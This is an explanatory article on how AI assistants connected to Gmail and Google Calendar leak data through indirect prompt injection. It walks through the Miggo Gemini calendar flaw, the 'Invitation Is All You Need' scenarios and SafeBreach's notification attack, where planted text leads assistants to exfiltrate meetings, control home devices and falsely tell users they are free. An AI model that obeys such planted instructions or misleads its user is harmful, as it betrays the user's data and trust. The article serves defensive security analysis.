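# The "AI integration gap": security failures where AI assistants connect to email and calendars

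## What the term covers and how an assistant is connected to an account

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot are well-known examples. Their makers let users link them to an email account and a calendar, so that the assistant can look things up there and carry out small tasks. The email service and the calendar each have rules about who may see what. Even if both enforce those rules correctly, private data can leak once an assistant reads from and acts on both. "AI integration gap" is a name for such failures.

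A request with nothing suspicious about it passes through all the parts that matter. A user types: "Am I free on Saturday?"

### From permission to reply

A user connects an assistant to a service such as Gmail or Google Calendar by setting up a connector, which gives the assistant permission to read or change data there. Mistral AI's *Google*, a help page for the company's Vibe assistant, describes connectors as integrations that use OAuth 2.0, a standard for delegating access. The user signs in with Google and approves a list of permissions. Google then issues the assistant a token, a sort of digital pass, so the assistant never stores the password.

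Each permission on the list is called a "scope". xAI's *Gmail & Google Calendar*, the documentation for the Grok assistant, describes different scopes for different actions. The basic Gmail connection lets Grok search and read mail. Grok needs a further scope to draft messages or move them to the trash, and another to send and forward them. An organisation's administrators decide whether to enable these additional scopes. The basic calendar connection lets Grok read events, but creating, changing and deleting them requires additional permission.

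In its guide for developers who connect AI applications to Workspace, Google promises that the assistant inherits the user's permissions. Anthropic makes the same promise for Claude in *Use Google Workspace connectors*, and OpenAI limits ChatGPT to content that the connected account can already reach. These limits address the concern that someone might use an assistant to get a colleague's files. They don't restrict who wrote the material the user can read, and much of the material in a mailbox or calendar comes from other people.

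When the question arrives, the application around the model (the ordinary software that runs the chat and uses the token) passes it to the model with a description of each available function, including its name, purpose and arguments. The model then produces either plain text or a tool call, a short structured object that asks the software to carry out an action by naming a function and filling in its arguments. The application, not the model, runs the function and collects the result. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes this exchange for developers.

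To answer a question about Saturday, an assistant would naturally call a function that lists events. Google's Workspace guide suggests testing a new connection by asking "When is my next meeting with Ariel?", which should make the assistant call a function named calendar.list_events, even though the user names neither the function nor the service. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how the Gemini model that converses with the user also works as an orchestrator, drawing up a series of tasks and passing them to specialised agents. One of these is a Calendar agent, which has its own tools for finding a free slot or scheduling a meeting.

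The calendar now returns Saturday's events. According to Miggo, a security company that built an attack on this behaviour, Gemini parses event titles, times, attendees and descriptions to answer a question about the day's schedule. Grok's connector has a separate free/busy lookup, and a lookup of that sort could answer the Saturday question without fetching any event text. But people usually want to know what the events are and who will be there, so the assistant has to fetch that text.

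The application appends the result to what it has already sent and calls the model again. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer, and the model reads it as one sequence even though it comes from several authors. Suppose Saturday's calendar holds a dentist's appointment that the user typed in and a workshop invitation with a three-paragraph description from an organiser the user has never met. The context now contains the assistant maker's standing instructions, the user's five-word request, the user's note about the dentist and the organiser's three paragraphs.

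The application labels each part of the model's input. In Google's interface, the user's message has the role "user", and the calendar data comes back as a function response with an identifier that matches it to the call. The label records which function returned the text but not who wrote it. The organiser's name, if included, is another line in the same data. The label also does not block commands in the text. Training can make a model more likely to treat a function response as information and ignore any commands inside it, but the model still receives both the label and the commands, and its output depends on all of its input.

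The model usually replies next, telling the user that the dentist appointment is at ten, the workshop starts at two, and the hours between are free. But it can also make another tool call. If the user had also asked it to schedule lunch with Ariel in any free slot, the model would have produced a request to create an event, in the same format as its request to list events. The application would then have run that request if the connector's scopes allowed it. This loop can repeat many times, and the model can use the result of one tool call in the next.

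Many products ask for the user's consent between the tool call and the action. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) shows a user telling Gemini to delete everything on a Saturday; Gemini lists three events and waits for the user to confirm. Claude by default asks before each action it takes on the user's behalf, though owners of Team and Enterprise plans can let members skip this for certain actions. ChatGPT's settings range from asking every time to allowing all actions, but the latter is available only for eligible apps or accounts. OpenAI notes that these settings affect when ChatGPT asks but don't change its access.

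### Instructions from outside

The organiser's three paragraphs could also contain a sentence meant for the assistant rather than the guest. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in content that an assistant later reads and may follow. Google's 2025 post distinguishes it from direct prompt injection, in which an attacker types the commands into the prompt, and lists emails, documents and calendar invites as possible carriers.

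*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user supplies the text that manipulates the model. Earlier work on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to make a model drop its task or reveal its hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models that could search the web, open pages, read and send email, look through an address book and store notes. In one demonstration, a planted email led the assistant to read the address book and send the same message to the contacts, so the text spread like a computer worm. They also tested a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding instructions in the code of a web page that the user had open beside the chat.

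The mock assistant worked only on content the researchers had prepared and could not reach any real system. The email demonstration therefore shows that the attack was possible with 2023 models, but not how often it occurs in real mailboxes. The paper's argument that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions" has lasted, and it applies to an assistant that fetches calendar entries into its context, because that is a form of retrieval.

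Later definitions are wider. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) includes malicious instructions in the tools as well as the data that a model uses, and adds that an attack may need no input from the user. In ChatGPT, for example, an eligible user can set up a task that runs whenever a matching email arrives in Gmail, so an outsider's message can both start the run and supply the text that the model reads. If the task reaches an action that requires approval, the task pauses until the user reviews that action.

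### When a failure counts as an integration gap

An injected instruction needs something to work with, and connectors provide it. A failure belongs to the AI integration gap when it meets three conditions:

- each service enforces its own policy correctly;
- the assistant acts within the permissions it holds;
- the combined result breaks a policy the user relied on.

"Permissions" here means what the connector allows, which is often more than the user intended. An assistant with the scope for sending mail acts within its permissions when it sends any email, even one the user would never have wanted. The policy in the last condition may be unwritten. For example, most people count on strangers not being able to read their mail, though they have never set that rule anywhere.

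The definition does not require an attacker. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a meeting invitation from last week's emails, and the assistant copies a colleague's medical news into the description, where every guest can see it. Both services work and the assistant has permission, but the assistant still breaks a confidence. An outsider can cause the same result deliberately through indirect prompt injection. Indirect prompt injection can also cause harm unrelated to the gap. Greshake and colleagues used it to make Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly, which involved no second service and leaked nothing.

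"AI integration gap" is a descriptive label, and security research has not settled on a definition for it. In business writing, the phrase means something else. Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications, uses it for the difficulty companies have getting AI tools to work with their existing systems. In its survey, 78% of enterprise leaders reported this difficulty.

If a thief steals a user's password, signs in to the mailbox and reads it, the incident falls outside the security sense of "AI integration gap", because the email service accepted correct credentials and no assistant took part. It would still fall outside if the thief then used the victim's own assistant to search the mailbox faster, because the harm came from the sign-in.

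A calendar bug that shows private events to strangers also falls outside the term, because the calendar has failed to enforce its own policy. An assistant might display the events, but fixing the calendar would stop the leak whether or not an assistant was connected.

In the last case, a stranger sends an invitation for Saturday. Its description tells the assistant to summarise the user's recent mail in a new event that the sender can see. When the user asks, "Am I free on Saturday?", the assistant fetches the invitation, follows its instructions, creates the event and answers that the afternoon is clear. The calendar worked as intended when it accepted an outside invitation. Gmail provided mail to a connector that the user had authorised, and the connector's scopes covered creating the event. Yet the stranger now has a summary of the user's mail. The term covers this case, which is also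 an example of what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

The invitation case resembles a real demonstration from September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* describes how Eito Miyamura, a security researcher, used an invitation to make ChatGPT search the victim's Gmail. OpenAI had introduced the Gmail and Calendar connectors about a month earlier. Whether the invented case would succeed in a particular product depends a good deal on the consent settings. An assistant that asks before every calendar change would show the user the new event, and the user might notice something odd or might simply approve it.

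Jailbreaking is a separate problem, although it shares techniques with these attacks and people often mention the two together. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model past its maker's restrictions, for instance by inventing a scenario in which the model has none. The user wants the result, which violates the maker's policy. Nassi and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect injection by the user's role, which is attacker in the first and victim in the second. When Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, it ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak prompt but followed a similar prompt that arrived through a web page. A check on the output still deleted some plainly forbidden answers partway through, but even then the model kept following the injected instructions in later replies.

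## How secure services can form an insecure combination

The stranger's invitation for Saturday closely resembles a real case. In January 2026, Miggo published a flaw that let the sender of a calendar invitation use Gemini to copy a user's private meetings into an event the sender could read. Google confirmed the flaw and has since mitigated it. Somebody had deliberately granted each permission the attack used, and for a good reason.

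### The Gemini calendar flaw

Miggo's researchers created a calendar event and invited the target. They wrote instructions for Gemini in the event's description, using everyday language and no code. The text had no effect in the calendar because nothing had yet passed it to a model.

That changed when the user asked Gemini a routine question about the schedule, such as whether Saturday was free. To answer, Gemini loaded the relevant events, including the planted one. The instructions in the planted event applied to a question about any event, so the user didn't have to open the invitation or mention it.

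Gemini then summarised all of the user's meetings on a chosen day, including private ones, and created a new event with the summary in its description. It told the user only that the time was free. According to Miggo, the attacker could read the new event "in many enterprise calendar configurations".

Miggo calls the result an authorisation bypass. The term fits the outcome, since someone read meetings that the calendar's settings should have hidden, but it is a little misleading about the mechanism. Gemini acted as a confused deputy. It requested the private meetings using the user's authority, and the calendar correctly granted access.

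Miggo, the company that found the flaw, demonstrated it but gave no success rate over repeated attempts. Google's confirmation is good evidence that the attack path existed, but it is no evidence that anyone outside the research team used it.

### Four permissions and one leak

The attack needed four permissions, and none of them looks reckless by itself.

| Who holds it | The permission | Its ordinary purpose | Its part in the attack |
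|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Send the user an invitation | People can propose meetings | Put instructions in the calendar |
| Assistant | Read all the user's events | It can answer questions about the schedule | Brought the instructions and the private meetings into one context |
| Assistant | Create events | It can book meetings | Wrote the summary into a new event |
| Outsider | Read events visible to them | People can see each other's plans | Delivered the summary |

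"Outsider" here means anyone who may not read the private meetings, and that can include a colleague.

The general argument that security does not survive composition rests on five premises:

1. A service rules on one request at a time: may this person or program read this event, or create that one?
2. An assistant holds several permissions together and can use them all while handling a single question.
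3. Any text in the context can influence any later tool call, including what goes into it.
4. The people who can read the place where an assistant writes may differ from the people who can read the place where it found the data.
5. No component compares those two groups of people.

If all five conditions hold, private data can reach someone who had no right to read it at its source, even though every request along the way is legitimate.

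When someone asks for a calendar item, the calendar checks whether that person may read it. The user is relying on a different rule. If text from a source ends up in a destination, everyone who may read the destination should already be allowed to read the source. The calendar can't apply this rule because the request to create an event contains a description but no record of where the description came from.

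In Google Calendar, someone can easily have access to a new event but not to the private meetings it summarizes. According to Google's *Change the visibility of events or tasks on your calendar*, someone with permission to "see all event details" sees an event marked private only as "Busy", but sees an event with default visibility in full. Suppose the attacker is a colleague with that permission, which is one arrangement that would fit Miggo's description. The colleague can't read the private meetings, but if Gemini gives the new event default visibility, the colleague can read the summary of them there.

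So the last step depended on the organisation's calendar settings. According to Google, administrators can limit how much outsiders see of users' calendars, and individual users can't exceed that limit. If the limit was free/busy information, an outsider would have seen a blocked-out hour but no description. Among colleagues, the default can be no sharing, free/busy only, or all information. The same flaw in Gemini could therefore leak a day's meetings at one company and nothing at another. Some press coverage left out this condition. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) included it, but referred to "some" configurations where Miggo had said "many". SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reported only that the attacker could access the event.

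Oddly, the data in this case started and finished in the same service, so a combination doesn't need two products. *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks through tools), defines a compositional attack by its operations, such as reading a file and then forwarding a message. Each operation can be legitimate, and whether the whole crosses a boundary depends on their order, their arguments and who authorised them. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) treats the sequence itself as the threat, because permitted calls can together allow more than any single policy was meant to grant.

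The premises show that a combination can leak, not that it must. An assistant that writes only to notes that the user alone can read, for example, always satisfies R(d) ⊆ R(s). But users often want to break this rule. Someone who asks an assistant to email Saturday's plans to a friend is deliberately widening the audience. The rule therefore needs an exception for what the user requests, and the assistant can mistake a stranger's text in the same context for such a request.

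### How the paths multiply

Four permissions were enough for one leak, and a typical connected assistant has many more. For example, an assistant might have four sources it can read (email, calendar, stored files and contacts) and five outlets (sending an email, creating an event, editing a shared document, requesting a web page, and showing the user a link or image). If all of these share one context, text from any source can reach any outlet, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 flows, and each needs a rule.

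The job looks much smaller to the owners of the separate services, who have only nine permissions to consider, one for each source and outlet. With ten sources and ten outlets, there are 20 permissions but 100 flows. A new connector that can both read and write adds a flow to every outlet and a flow from every source.

Different data flows also need different rules. Contacts have to flow into outgoing email so that the assistant can address messages. Private email should rarely flow into a web request. Whether calendar data should flow into a new calendar event, as it did in the Gemini case, depends on who can see the event and whether the user wanted it.

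Twenty is probably an undercount. The Hacker News, reporting on Miggo's findings and other flaws from the same period, quotes the security company Praetorian's warning that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to is a potential way out for data. An outlet can also later become a source. For example, an assistant might copy text from an email into a calendar event on Monday and read the event on Thursday, when nothing shows that the text came from an email.

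Separating the contexts reduces the number of flows. If one group has two of the sources and three of the outlets, and the other has the remaining two sources and two outlets, there are 6 + 4 = 10 flows, provided nothing passes between the groups. But if email and the calendar are in different groups, the assistant can no longer find a date in an email and check it against the calendar, which is why many people connected them.

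Defences that work well separately can also fail in combination. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a prompt-injection detector, a filter on retrieved documents and a safety classifier may each do well alone but still fail against an attacker who works through them over a long interaction. It lists system-wide guarantees among the field's open problems, including a guarantee that an application will keep data confidential whatever text it retrieves.

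### The lethal trifecta

A table of 20 flows may help an engineer, but it is little use to someone deciding whether to switch on a connector. A shorter test has become popular for that decision. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against combining three capabilities in one assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outwards. He claims that an attacker can easily get an assistant with all three to hand over the user's data.

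An attacker who injects text has a chance of directing the model to collect private data and send it to them through the outward path. The model won't follow the injected instructions every time, since its output varies from run to run, but the attacker can keep rewording them and trying again.

A single tool can provide all three capabilities. Reading a mailbox gives an assistant both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can email the user, and permission to send mail lets it send data out. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read private code and public issues, which an attacker might have filed, and it could publish proposed changes.

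In the Gemini case, the private meetings and the stranger's invitation are easy to spot. The outward path is harder to spot because few people think of creating a calendar event as a way to send a message. Someone who had checked that the assistant couldn't send email might have wrongly concluded that it had no outward path.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported this kind of theft since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He adds that the makers fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the path through which the data left. Such a repair blocked only the path someone had found, and the model could still follow a stranger's instructions.

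### What harm remains when one capability is missing

The trifecta is a test for data theft, though it is easily mistaken for a general safety test. Removing one capability at a time shows the difference.

An assistant that cannot send data out can still mislead its user. Gemini's reply in the Miggo attack was a small example, since a user with meetings that day might have relied on it and accepted another booking. *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) describes how planted text might also lead Gemini to recommend a scam website or a fake meeting link. If the assistant can still delete events, an attacker could send an invitation with instructions to delete everything on Saturday, and the user could miss appointments even though the attacker would learn nothing.

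ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode comes close to this arrangement by limiting the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges in *Lockdown Mode* that injected text can still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response". The mode also restricts features. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that web browsing falls back on stored copies of pages, search results may be outdated, and Deep Research and Agent Mode, which handle longer tasks, stop working. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says most users do not need the mode.

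Even if an AI assistant has no access to private data, an attacker may be able to use it to do other harm, such as turning on someone's boiler. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that researchers used invitations and emails to make Gemini control smart-home devices.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to cover such cases. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these in a session: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes deleting an event or unlocking a door. An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

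In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the inclusion of state changes in Meta's rule, which his trifecta had left out. He then added a correction because the rule accepts the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state, which can do harm even without access to private data. Meta aims only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and it says the rule does not prevent false information in answers.

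Removing untrusted content is the most fundamental fix because it keeps an attacker's instructions from reaching the assistant. Meta describes a hypothetical email assistant that processes messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This protection fails if someone takes over a friend's account, and it leaves the assistant unable to read most of the mailbox. It also doesn't prevent mistakes that involve no attacker, as with the assistant that copied a colleague's medical news into an invitation.

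### Where the fault lies

The leak required every permission in the table, so withdrawing any one would have stopped it. People who argue about whose fault the flaw was are therefore partly arguing about which repair is easiest and which would also stop the next attack.

Google Calendar often adds invitations before the user has answered them. Captain recommends changing the setting so that they appear only after a reply, which would have stopped the attack against anyone who ignored the invitation. The change is slightly inconvenient because flight confirmations and ticket bookings no longer appear automatically. It also doesn't protect users who accept the invitation, and an attacker can make a meeting sound worth accepting. An assistant that also reads email may still process the same text in an email.

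The calendar's owner could instead limit what other people see. If the organisation shares only free/busy information, people with that level of access can't read the new event's details. Colleagues also lose the details they use to plan around one another, which is a serious loss in some offices and hardly matters in others. Either setting is sensible for a cautious user. Still, blaming the calendar seems a weak diagnosis, because the software worked as intended. Accepting invitations from strangers is part of a calendar's purpose, and an event description could do little more than mislead its reader until an assistant with the power to act began reading it too.

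If the calendar worked correctly, the model may be at fault. A model that treated the description purely as information would have answered the question and done nothing else. This fix is attractive because the user loses nothing, but it is unclear whether anyone can build such a model. In October 2025, Meta called prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models, and the instructions in Miggo's invitation resembled requests a user might really make.

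More recent results are better. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. None of 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The models ran in auto mode, in which software rather than a person decides whether to allow an action. Willison said he would love to believe the problem is solved, but asked for more independent confirmation.

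If 720 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% (three divided by 720, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). Attempts at the same scenario probably tend to have the same result, so the number of independent trials may be nearer 72, which raises the upper limit to about 4%. Both figures apply only to attacks like those in the test. The test covered programming, with an extra check on the model's actions, so it doesn't show how a model alone would handle a calendar. Better models may well make these attacks rare, but an attacker who can send thousands of invitations could still benefit from a rare success.

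The remaining diagnosis is that the connection was at fault, because the software brought together a stranger's text, private meetings and the power to publish, with no rule about what could pass between them. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers, similarly attributes the insecurity of agents to "architectural coupling", in which weak isolation lets a problem in one layer spread to others. Two-thirds of the papers dealt with inputs to the model, such as injected prompts, and only 4.7% with the actions it takes. Those shares measure what researchers have studied and can't show which layer causes more harm.

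One fix at the connection is a consent prompt, but it would have stopped the attack only if the user had objected, which people often fail to do. Willison also reports that Anthropic tested 1,053 paid developers by replacing one permission request in a programming session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published the figure to support its own automatic alternative, and a calendar user who sees one request a week may be more attentive than a programmer who sees dozens. Even so, relying on confirmation alone would be unwise.

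Another repair, which doesn't require judging the text, is for the software to mark an event private whenever the assistant creates it after reading private events. Under Google's visibility rules, people with permission only to see event details would then see just "Busy". Only people with permission to change the calendar could read the description, and they can already read the private meetings. R(d) would no longer be larger than R(s), so Miggo's leak would have failed even if the model had followed the instructions in the invitation. The software would have to enforce this outside the model, since instructions that can make a model create an event might also make it change the event's visibility.

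The drawback is small for this one flow, since colleagues just wouldn't see what a new meeting was about until the user chose to show them. But events with guests would need a further rule, and the fix doesn't address the other 19 flows in the example. The connection diagnosis, which I find the most convincing of the three, correctly identifies the missing rule, but fixing every flow this way would take a great many rules. The fix also wouldn't have stopped Gemini's false reply, because that reply only had to reach the user.

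## The assumption that data in a user's own account is safe

The Gemini calendar flaw depended both on a missing rule about who could read what and on the assumption that anything in a user's own account is safe for the assistant to act on. This assumption is so natural that people rarely state it. They talk about "my inbox" and "my calendar" as if everything inside were fully theirs.

### Four meanings of "my data"

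When users call data "mine", they may be talking about who stores it, who may read it, who wrote it, or whose wishes it expresses. Google stores both the dentist's appointment and the workshop invitation on Saturday's calendar in the user's account, and the same sharing settings can govern who else sees them. But the user wrote the appointment to record their own plans, while a stranger wrote the invitation to ask the user to attend.

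An inbox is private, but almost anyone can send text to it. This has always suited email because a person who opens a message from a stranger knows it's from a stranger. A strong password and a security key restrict who can read the inbox, but not what other people send to it.

Text that a user wrote may not say what they want now. They might leave an angry resignation letter in the drafts folder, or write "cancel the gym" in a note and then change their mind. Neither is a request to act today. Someone else's text can also help define what the user wants, as Dana's email does when the user says, "Send Dana the slides she asks for in her email". Knowing who wrote a text therefore doesn't settle whether an assistant should act on it. It still helps the assistant decide, and most of the text in an inbox was written by someone other than the user.

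### How an invitation reaches a calendar

An invitation can appear among a user's own appointments before the user has responded to it, whereas an email stays in the inbox. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three options under a setting called "Add invitations to my calendar". With "From everyone", an invitation sent to the user's address goes straight onto the calendar. With "Only if the sender is known", it does so only if the sender is in the user's contacts, belongs to the same organisation or has interacted with the user before. With "When I respond to the invitation in email", nothing appears until the user replies. Changing the setting affects only new invitations, so an event that a stranger has already added remains on the calendar.

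It is hard to establish which option applies to someone who has never changed the setting. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced the known-senders option, when the default was to show everyone's invitations, according to Chrome Unboxed. The following year, 9to5Google covered an email in which Google promoted the option, and explained how to change the default "back" to accepting everyone. The word "back" suggests that some accounts had already moved to the known-senders option.

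Recent sources disagree about which invitations Google Calendar adds by default. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page the scheduling company updated in September 2026, gives known senders as the default. Note's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a short summary of a Google announcement from August 2026, gives "From everyone" for organisations that use Workspace. Both could be right if the default varies between accounts. Figueiredo's *Google Calendar "Unknown senders" email invitations* reports that Google enables the known-senders setting by default "for some users". Neither Google's help page for users nor its page for administrators, *Automatically add events to calendars*, names a default, so users have to check their own settings.

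*Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* (Grossi, 2026) explains why Brown University switched all its users' calendars from accepting invitations "From everyone" to accepting them only from known senders. Scammers were adding fake events to calendars, often without an accompanying email, which let them bypass the university's email filters. The events targeted people, with links to pages that steal passwords, but an invitation written to manipulate an AI assistant could reach a calendar the same way.

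The known-senders option stops strangers' events from appearing on the calendar automatically. It offers less protection against a former friend, a colleague or anyone else who has exchanged a message with the user. In August 2026, Google (2026) also announced that users could block a person, which removes the current event and stops further invitations from them. Blocking helps with repeated spam but is less useful against an attack that needs only one invitation, because the user has to recognise the event as hostile before asking the assistant about the week.

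### What a verified sender proves

Email services use three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to check some aspects of a message's origin. A message that passes all three is not necessarily safe for an assistant to follow.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving service checks whether the server delivering a message is on the list. It takes the domain to look up from the return address for undeliverable mail, which can differ from the sender's address that the reader sees.

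With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending system uses a private key to digitally sign the message and some of its headers, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone who controls the private key signed the message and that the signed parts haven't changed since.

Under DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), a message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the visible "From" address. The domain's owner can ask receiving services to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

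Suppose the workshop's organiser sends an email that passes all of this. The user has good evidence that the organiser's domain authorised the message, but no evidence of who at that domain wrote it or whether that person is honest. An attacker can buy a domain and set up all three standards for it, or open a free Gmail account and let Google sign the mail. A valid DKIM signature then confirms that the message wasn't altered after signing, including any instructions the attacker wrote for an assistant.

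Checks on an email's sending domain are still useful because they make it harder to impersonate a bank or an employer. But they don't show whether the sender has the authority to instruct the assistant. A user's manager may send a genuine email from the company's domain and still have no right to a summary of the user's medical appointments.

### "Invitation Is All You Need"

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (August 2025), Nassi and colleagues investigated how much harm someone could do just by sending an email or an invitation, or sharing a file. They studied Gemini's web and mobile applications and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini.

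The researchers imagine the victim as a private individual who uses Gemini to read email, arrange meetings and control home appliances. The attacker knows the victim's email address and has no expertise in attacking machine-learning systems. Possible attackers include a burglar, a marketer, an obsessive fan, and a boss or spouse who wants to know where the victim is. The researchers doubt that the calendar setting offers enough protection, partly because several of these people would count as known senders.

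The attacker puts instructions in the title of an event or the subject line of an email. The attack starts only when the victim asks Gemini a question such as "What's on my calendar this week?" The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to do something, but only something many people do several times a day.

Gemini's design already included some protection. Only the orchestrator, the model that plans the work, could start one of the specialised agents, and each agent kept its own context private. But the agents passed their output to the orchestrator, and the Calendar agent's output included the planted title. In many of the planted titles, the attacker claimed that the user had asked for the behaviour described. The attacker also told Gemini to wait for an ordinary remark, such as thanks, before acting. When the victim thanked Gemini for reading out the week's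 events, Gemini treated the attacker's text as the victim's own request and turned on the boiler.

The paper sorts 14 scenarios into five classes. Each arrow in the table points from the risk rating without defences to the rating with the defences the researchers propose.

| Class | How it works | Scenarios and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Planted text distorts one conversation | Abusive content (high → low); spam (medium → very low); phishing (very high → medium) |
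| Long-term memory poisoning | Planted text changes what Gemini remembers | Disinformation (low → very low) |
| Tool misuse | The agent that fetched the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding events (medium → very low) |
| Automatic agent invocation | The text sets off a different agent | Opening windows (critical → medium); turning on a boiler (high → low); switching lights (high → low) |
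| Automatic app invocation | The text opens another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium → very low); locating the user (high → low); streaming video of the user (critical → medium); leaking meetings (very high → medium); leaking emails (critical → medium); a worm (critical → medium) |

In one demonstration, Google Assistant read out a false medical result followed by abuse. In another, Gemini opened a web address containing the titles of six of the user's meetings, so the site's owner received them. In a third, the researchers made the phone join a Zoom call and stream video, which they did through both an invitation and an email.

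Nassi and colleagues describe all 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but they carried out only 11 themselves, all on their own accounts. They argue that phishing would work because Gemini had already displayed a link they chose, and that a worm would work because they had already extracted email data. The memory scenario comes from earlier work by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher.

#### How the risk ratings work

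The researchers adapted their rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each scenario gets an impact level and a likelihood level, and a grid combines the two into a risk rating.

A scenario's impact is its highest rating across four kinds of damage: financial, operational, physical or psychological, and privacy. For example, leaked emails are rated critical for privacy, so that scenario has critical impact even though the victim loses no money.

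Likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Most of the scenarios have the same scores:

- equipment: 3, because a laptop is enough;
- expertise: 2, for the computing skills of a graduate;
- window of opportunity: 3, because the attack can happen at any time;
- knowledge: 2, because the attacker needs the victim's email address;
- preparation time: 3, for less than a day;
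- user interaction: 2, because the victim has to ask a routine question.

The average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Phishing scores lower because the victim also has to type in personal details.

"Likelihood" here means roughly how easy an attack is. None of the six scores measures how many people are trying such attacks or how often Gemini follows the planted text, so an attack that fails nine times in ten could have the same score as one that always works.

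The paper's headline result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its list has ten such scenarios out of 14, which is 71%. The researchers may have counted video streaming twice, once for the invitation and once for the email, which would give 11 out of 15, or 73%. The difference hardly matters, and the same ten scenarios would still rate high or above if one of the six scores were a point lower.

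#### The reassessment

To reassess the risk, the researchers estimated how hard the attacks would become if an assistant had five defences that they propose: keeping the agents' contexts apart, checking inputs and outputs with simple rules, comparing what the assistant does with and without the outside data, requiring confirmation for actions that follow outside data, and preventing chains of tool calls. The abstract says that they reassessed the risk "in response to deployed mitigations", which could be misread as saying that they tested Gemini again after Google had fixed it.

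They assume that an attacker facing all five defences would need a cluster of specialised processors, expert knowledge of AI, details of the defences and several months to prepare. The likelihood score then falls to (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6, or about 1.17, which makes the attacks "unlikely", and no scenario rates above medium.

This result is much more fragile than the 73%. The "unlikely" band ends at 1.2, so one extra point on any score would move the attacks into "moderately likely". For example, if preparation took just under a month instead of several months, all six medium risks would return to high. The reassessment is best read as an argument that layered defences would help, with scores that reflect the researchers' judgement.

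Google's response overlapped with the proposals. The researchers reported their findings in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to work on them. It then required confirmation for more actions, tightened its handling of web addresses and improved the classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google made the fixes a priority but called the scenarios "theoretical", even though the researchers had filmed the attacks. Google says its defences held when it reran the original attacks and many variations, but this was an internal test and its statement gives no figures.

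### Messages from other apps

Something closer to an outside retest came from SafeBreach, the security company that employs Yair, one of the paper's three researchers. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how a researcher there planted instructions in phone notifications instead of calendar invitations.

Gemini on Android can read notifications aloud, including those from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram and ordinary text messages. Anyone who can make a notification appear on the phone can therefore get text to Gemini. Treating that text as safe goes well beyond the original assumption, since a WhatsApp message is not part of the user's Google account and reaches Gemini only because the phone displayed it.

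Notifications also carry the names of people the user knows. SafeBreach showed that a stranger's message could make Gemini announce a fake message from one of the user's real contacts. The stranger didn't need to know the contact's name, because Gemini could take it from another notification on the phone. A driver might hear, in the assistant's usual voice, that their manager wants them to upload some documents to a folder. People mostly ask for notifications aloud when they can't look at the phone to check them.

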